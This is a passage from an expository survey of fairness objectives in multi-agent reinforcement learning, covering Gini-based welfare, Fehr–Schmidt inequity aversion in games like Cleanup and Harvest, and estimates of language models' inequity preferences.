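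Zheng and colleagues also trained a planner to maximise an average of the agents' utilities, with more weight on those who earned less before tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on which objective one uses. The simulation can find good taxes for a given objective, but it can't show whether the richest agent should have a weight of zero.

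### Rank weights and logarithms

Other researchers use generalised Gini functions, in which the rank weights need not fall in equal steps. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) consider a learner that serves several users and receives a separate reward for each. They want the learner to respect the Pareto principle, treat identical users alike and favour Pigou–Dalton transfers. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses positive, decreasing weights, which meet all three conditions. The AI Economist does not quite meet the Pareto principle, because it gives the richest agent zero weight, so a gain for that agent alone leaves the product unchanged.

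A learner's rewards depend partly on chance, so its designer also has to choose between equality in expected rewards (ex ante) and equality in the rewards actually received (ex post). *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for applying the generalised Gini function to users' expected total rewards, because averaging the function's value over outcomes can't guarantee fair treatment.

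The ex ante view, which compares users' expected totals, makes most sense when the same users return many times. Suppose a learner gives 10 units to one of two users at random in each round. After a thousand rounds, their totals will be nearly equal, but after a single round one user has nothing. The ex ante objective is also harder to train on. It can't be split into a separate score for each step, because the weight on each user's reward depends on how the users' overall totals compare.

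A designer can also add the rank weights after training. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) leaves the learners selfish and modifies only the central program that divides resources between them. Each learner sends the program its estimate of the long-run payoff from each action, and the program adds a bonus for actions that improve a fairness score. If the rank weights are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, the bonus for a small gain to the person with 2 in our group of four is eight times the bonus for the same gain to the person with 8.

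If the person with 8 gives up a resource, their own payoff doesn't change, so this bonus is zero even when the resource goes to the person with 2. Kumar and Yeoh therefore add a correction that encourages well-off agents to hold back. In tests on ridesharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation, their system achieved better combinations of fairness and total payoff than strong alternatives. But it depends on accurate reports, which are easier to ensure if one organisation trained all the learners.

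Some recent work drops rank weights and uses G only to measure the results. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) train agents for proportional fairness, maximising the sum of the logarithms of each agent's expected total reward. A 1% gain then counts the same whoever receives it, as in Atkinson's function with η at 1. In Cleanup with seven agents, these agents together ate about 120 apples per episode, in fairly equal shares. A group trained to maximise total reward ate about 40, and G was near 0.8 because only two agents harvested any.

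Agents trained to maximise the total number of apples ended up with fewer than agents trained on another objective. They must have failed to learn well, because no other objective could have produced more apples if they had succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that when all agents receive the same reward, each has trouble telling whether its own actions contributed to it. Proportional fairness reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With the paper's main algorithm, agents that put a weight of 0.7 on other agents' logarithms and 1 on their own ate more apples than agents that weighted everyone equally.

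### When the same behaviour earns different rewards

The Fehr–Schmidt penalties encourage cooperation in these games partly because agents that behave alike earn about the same, so a large lead usually means someone is free-riding. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which agents earn different amounts for the same behavior. In its version of Harvest, five agents earn 0.5 per apple and five earn 1.5. If everyone eats 10 apples, the low-reward agents have 5 each and the others have 15, although nobody has free-ridden.

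With ordinary Fehr–Schmidt penalties, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty that low-reward agents received for earning less than the others.

They also tried social value orientation, a method that penalises an agent when the ratio between its own reward and the average reward of the others moves away from a target. With this penalty, the low-reward agents turned aggressive. Agents in this game can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, and removing a richer agent narrows the gap without adding apples to anyone's total. Both types fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, so Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were aiming at them.

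To prevent this, Demir and colleagues score each agent's running total against its own past range, from 0 at its lowest total so far to 1 at its highest. Their example is two prisoners, the second of whom always serves five extra years because of an earlier conviction. Depending on what both do, the first serves 0 to 3 years and the second 5 to 8. If they cooperate, they serve 1 and 6 years. This puts each of them two thirds of the way from their worst outcome to their best, so neither counts as ahead.

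The new method also needs less information. An agent can read the current scores of the agents it can see. For the rest, it keeps timestamped estimates, and when it meets other agents it copies whichever estimate is the most recent. Its estimates for distant agents may therefore be second-hand and out of date. Even so, learners with local information performed about as well as those that always knew everyone's score. In Harvest, both types of agent now harvested actively and spent similar amounts of time out of the game.

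However, an agent that equalises these scores may tolerate very unequal payoffs. If one agent's running total has never been above 1 and another's has reached 20, both score 1 at their highest point. The first agent may have a narrow range because it earns little from each apple or because others have always kept it away from the apples, and the score is the same either way. The method measures each agent's performance relative to its own past, which helps cooperation in these games but could hide lasting poverty.

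### Judging others by one's own rewards

Demir's agents still have to tell each other how they are doing. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees, what it does and what it sees next. During training, it also receives the other agents' observations and actions, and it applies the same model to them. If an agent has learned that eating an apple earns it 1, it predicts that another agent also earns 1 for eating one. It can then keep a running total of the other agent's predicted rewards without ever seeing the real ones. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

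Running totals of reward can be misleading in Cleanup, because an agent that has spent its time cleaning looks poor even if it is about to harvest a full orchard. Mohamed and colleagues therefore apply the Fehr–Schmidt penalties to past and expected future rewards together. Each agent has learned to estimate the future reward from a given position, and it uses this to value the positions of others.

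With five agents that could see the whole map, the average results in Cleanup were:

| Learner | Apples per episode | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, sees others' rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Fehr–Schmidt, sees others' rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Fehr–Schmidt, own reward model and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

The benevolent learner, which gains whenever the others' average reward rises, was the most productive of the learners tuned for total output. But its group split into eaters and cleaners, with the richest agent eating a third of the apples and the two poorest doing 96% of the cleaning. The learner in the last row produced 12% less, but each of its five agents got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

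From these averages, G is at least 0.27 for the benevolent group and at most 0.06 for the last group. An agent that ranked the two results by μ(1 − κG) would choose the more equal one if κ were above about 0.55.

Agents that guessed each other's rewards did better than agents that saw them. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the true rewards make a cleaner look too far behind. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating altogether, so only a weak penalty was usable. But of the two Fehr–Schmidt learners in the table, only the one that guesses rewards also has the look-ahead. Without the look-ahead, this learner ate about half as many apples, fewer than the one that saw the true rewards. The improvement therefore seems to come from looking ahead rather than from guessing.

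The loss in output that comes with equality also depends on group size. With seven agents, the Fehr–Schmidt learner with the look-ahead produced 1,006 apples, 61% fewer than the benevolent learner's 2,609. With three agents, the difference was 34%. In that smaller group, Fehr–Schmidt agents that saw the true rewards did better than those that guessed them, both in total and for the poorest agent. The 12% loss is therefore a result for one group size and shouldn't be treated as the usual loss from near-equality.

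In Harvest, Fehr–Schmidt agents that saw the true rewards ended with an average total of −1,935, because they fired at one another instead of harvesting. Results varied greatly between runs. Hughes and colleagues had found that the penalty for being behind helped in Harvest, but they used five agents and a different learning algorithm. The same motive can evidently lead to useful policing or destructive fighting, so a designer can't assume that an α that works in one setting is safe in another.

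### Taking turns

In some tasks, agents cannot all do equally well at the same time. In a game called Escape Room, five agents can leave through a door only if at least three of them pull a lever. Each agent that pulls the lever gets a reward of −1, and each agent at the door gets 10. The highest possible total is 17, from rewards of (−1, −1, −1, 10, 10), which have a G of 0.78. If the agents took turns over many episodes, each would average 3.4 and the G of those averages would be zero.

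When learners reached the highest total reward in Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, the same three agents pulled the lever every time. To change this, each agent can record everyone's estimated rewards in past episodes and discount its own gains if it has been ahead. With this record, the Fehr–Schmidt agents shared the work in all eight runs. The poorest agent then gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1, but the total reward fell from 17 to about 13.

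The total fell because the agents had no way to know whose turn it was to pull the lever. Each pulled it at the first step about 35% of the time, independently of the others, so exactly three pulled in only 18% of episodes. Giving them the true rewards in a shared ledger hardly helped, because they already knew well enough who had been pulling the lever. They still lacked a way to agree on who should pull it next.

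### When agents value things differently

An agent that uses its own rewards to judge those of others will misjudge them if they value different things. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Cleanup by giving two of the five agents a reward of 2 per apple and the other three a reward of 1. The Fehr–Schmidt agents with the look-ahead still divided the apples almost equally, so the first two each ended up with about twice the reward of the others. Agents that saw the true rewards didn't correct this inequality either.

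The agents achieved near-equality in apples but not in reward, so whether the result is unfair depends on which of the two they should equalise. The result may satisfy a designer who thinks that people shouldn't get less just because they enjoy apples more. To equalise rewards, the agents would have to learn what others value, and the designer would need a common unit for their rewards.

### Why inequity aversion failed under a partial view

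Mohamed and colleagues also limited each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window around itself. The agents still received each other's observations during training, but each observation now showed only the area around the agent that made it. In Cleanup, the Fehr–Schmidt learner that had earlier divided the apples evenly now harvested none.

Bad guesses about rewards were not the cause. The correlation between estimated and true rewards stayed between 0.98 and 0.99, as high as with the full view. To find the real cause, Mohamed and colleagues ran Fehr–Schmidt learners with and without the look-ahead:

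| Source of others' rewards | Apples without look-ahead | Apples with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward model | 111 | 0 |
| True rewards | 573 | 0 |

The look-ahead stopped agents from harvesting even when they knew the true rewards. An agent learns to estimate future reward from the views it has had itself. An agent in the orchard may not have learned to value a view like the cleaner's, which is mostly river and waste, so it misjudges how much reward the cleaner will get. It then avoids eating because it wrongly believes it is already too far ahead.

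The difference between 111 and 573 is harder to interpret because the learner that reached 573 had settings tuned for it, while the one that reached 111 used weights chosen for the version with the look-ahead. The total of 111 may reflect unsuitable weights rather than poor estimates. Giving the agents memory also helped, raising the total for the learner with its own reward model and the look-ahead to about 400 apples.

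A benevolent learner that used its own model to judge others still produced about 1,280 apples with the partial view, as many as with the full view. It used these estimates to decide how much credit to give its actions, but they didn't change its reward, so errors mainly made its training noisier. For the Fehr–Schmidt learner, a gap estimated by mistake adds a penalty to the reward, which the agent tries to avoid.

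Mohamed and colleagues also note that when an agent can't tell exactly what another earned, its model predicts the average reward, so the penalty can be wrong in the same way as one computed from expected payoffs. This hardly matters in Cleanup, because an agent can see whether another has eaten an apple.

### Inferring α and β from behaviour

Designers choose α and β for the agents in these games, but other researchers estimate these weights from an agent's behaviour. Dizaji (2024), in *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching*, rearranged Hughes and colleagues' formula to calculate α and β from the rewards of agents in an extended AI Economist. The study found some evidence that agents under a more collectivist government became more averse to being ahead. But these agents were trying to maximise their own utility, with no inequality penalty,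 so the estimates may describe how the government made their rewards move together rather than the agents' preferences.

Researchers don't add an explicit inequality penalty to large language models for these tests, so they estimate α and β from the models' choices. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542 for Google's Gemma in the ultimatum game. A responder with that α would reject any offer below 24% of the total, but the same study reports that Gemma accepted any positive offer, which implies an α of zero and makes the α estimate unreliable. The study also describes a β above α as a reversal of the human pattern, but β was at least as large as α in most of the human estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected.

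Even a consistent estimate of a model's preferences might not predict what it does in other settings. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave language models 15 standard tests of preferences and had them play three social dilemmas. They estimated how much weight each model put on its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also allowed for mistakes such as planning only one step ahead, because a model can look selfish when it has only failed to foresee the benefits of cooperating.

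Weights estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the dilemmas. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann found a similar problem with people's α and β. However, models fitted to one dilemma had some predictive value in the others.

Abels and colleagues also instructed the language models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. The models' choices broadly reflected these instructions, but the estimated weights varied across models and games. Neither an instruction to care about equality nor a questionnaire reliably shows how much of its own payoff a model will give up, so anyone who gives a model that instruction should test it in the kind of situation where it will act.
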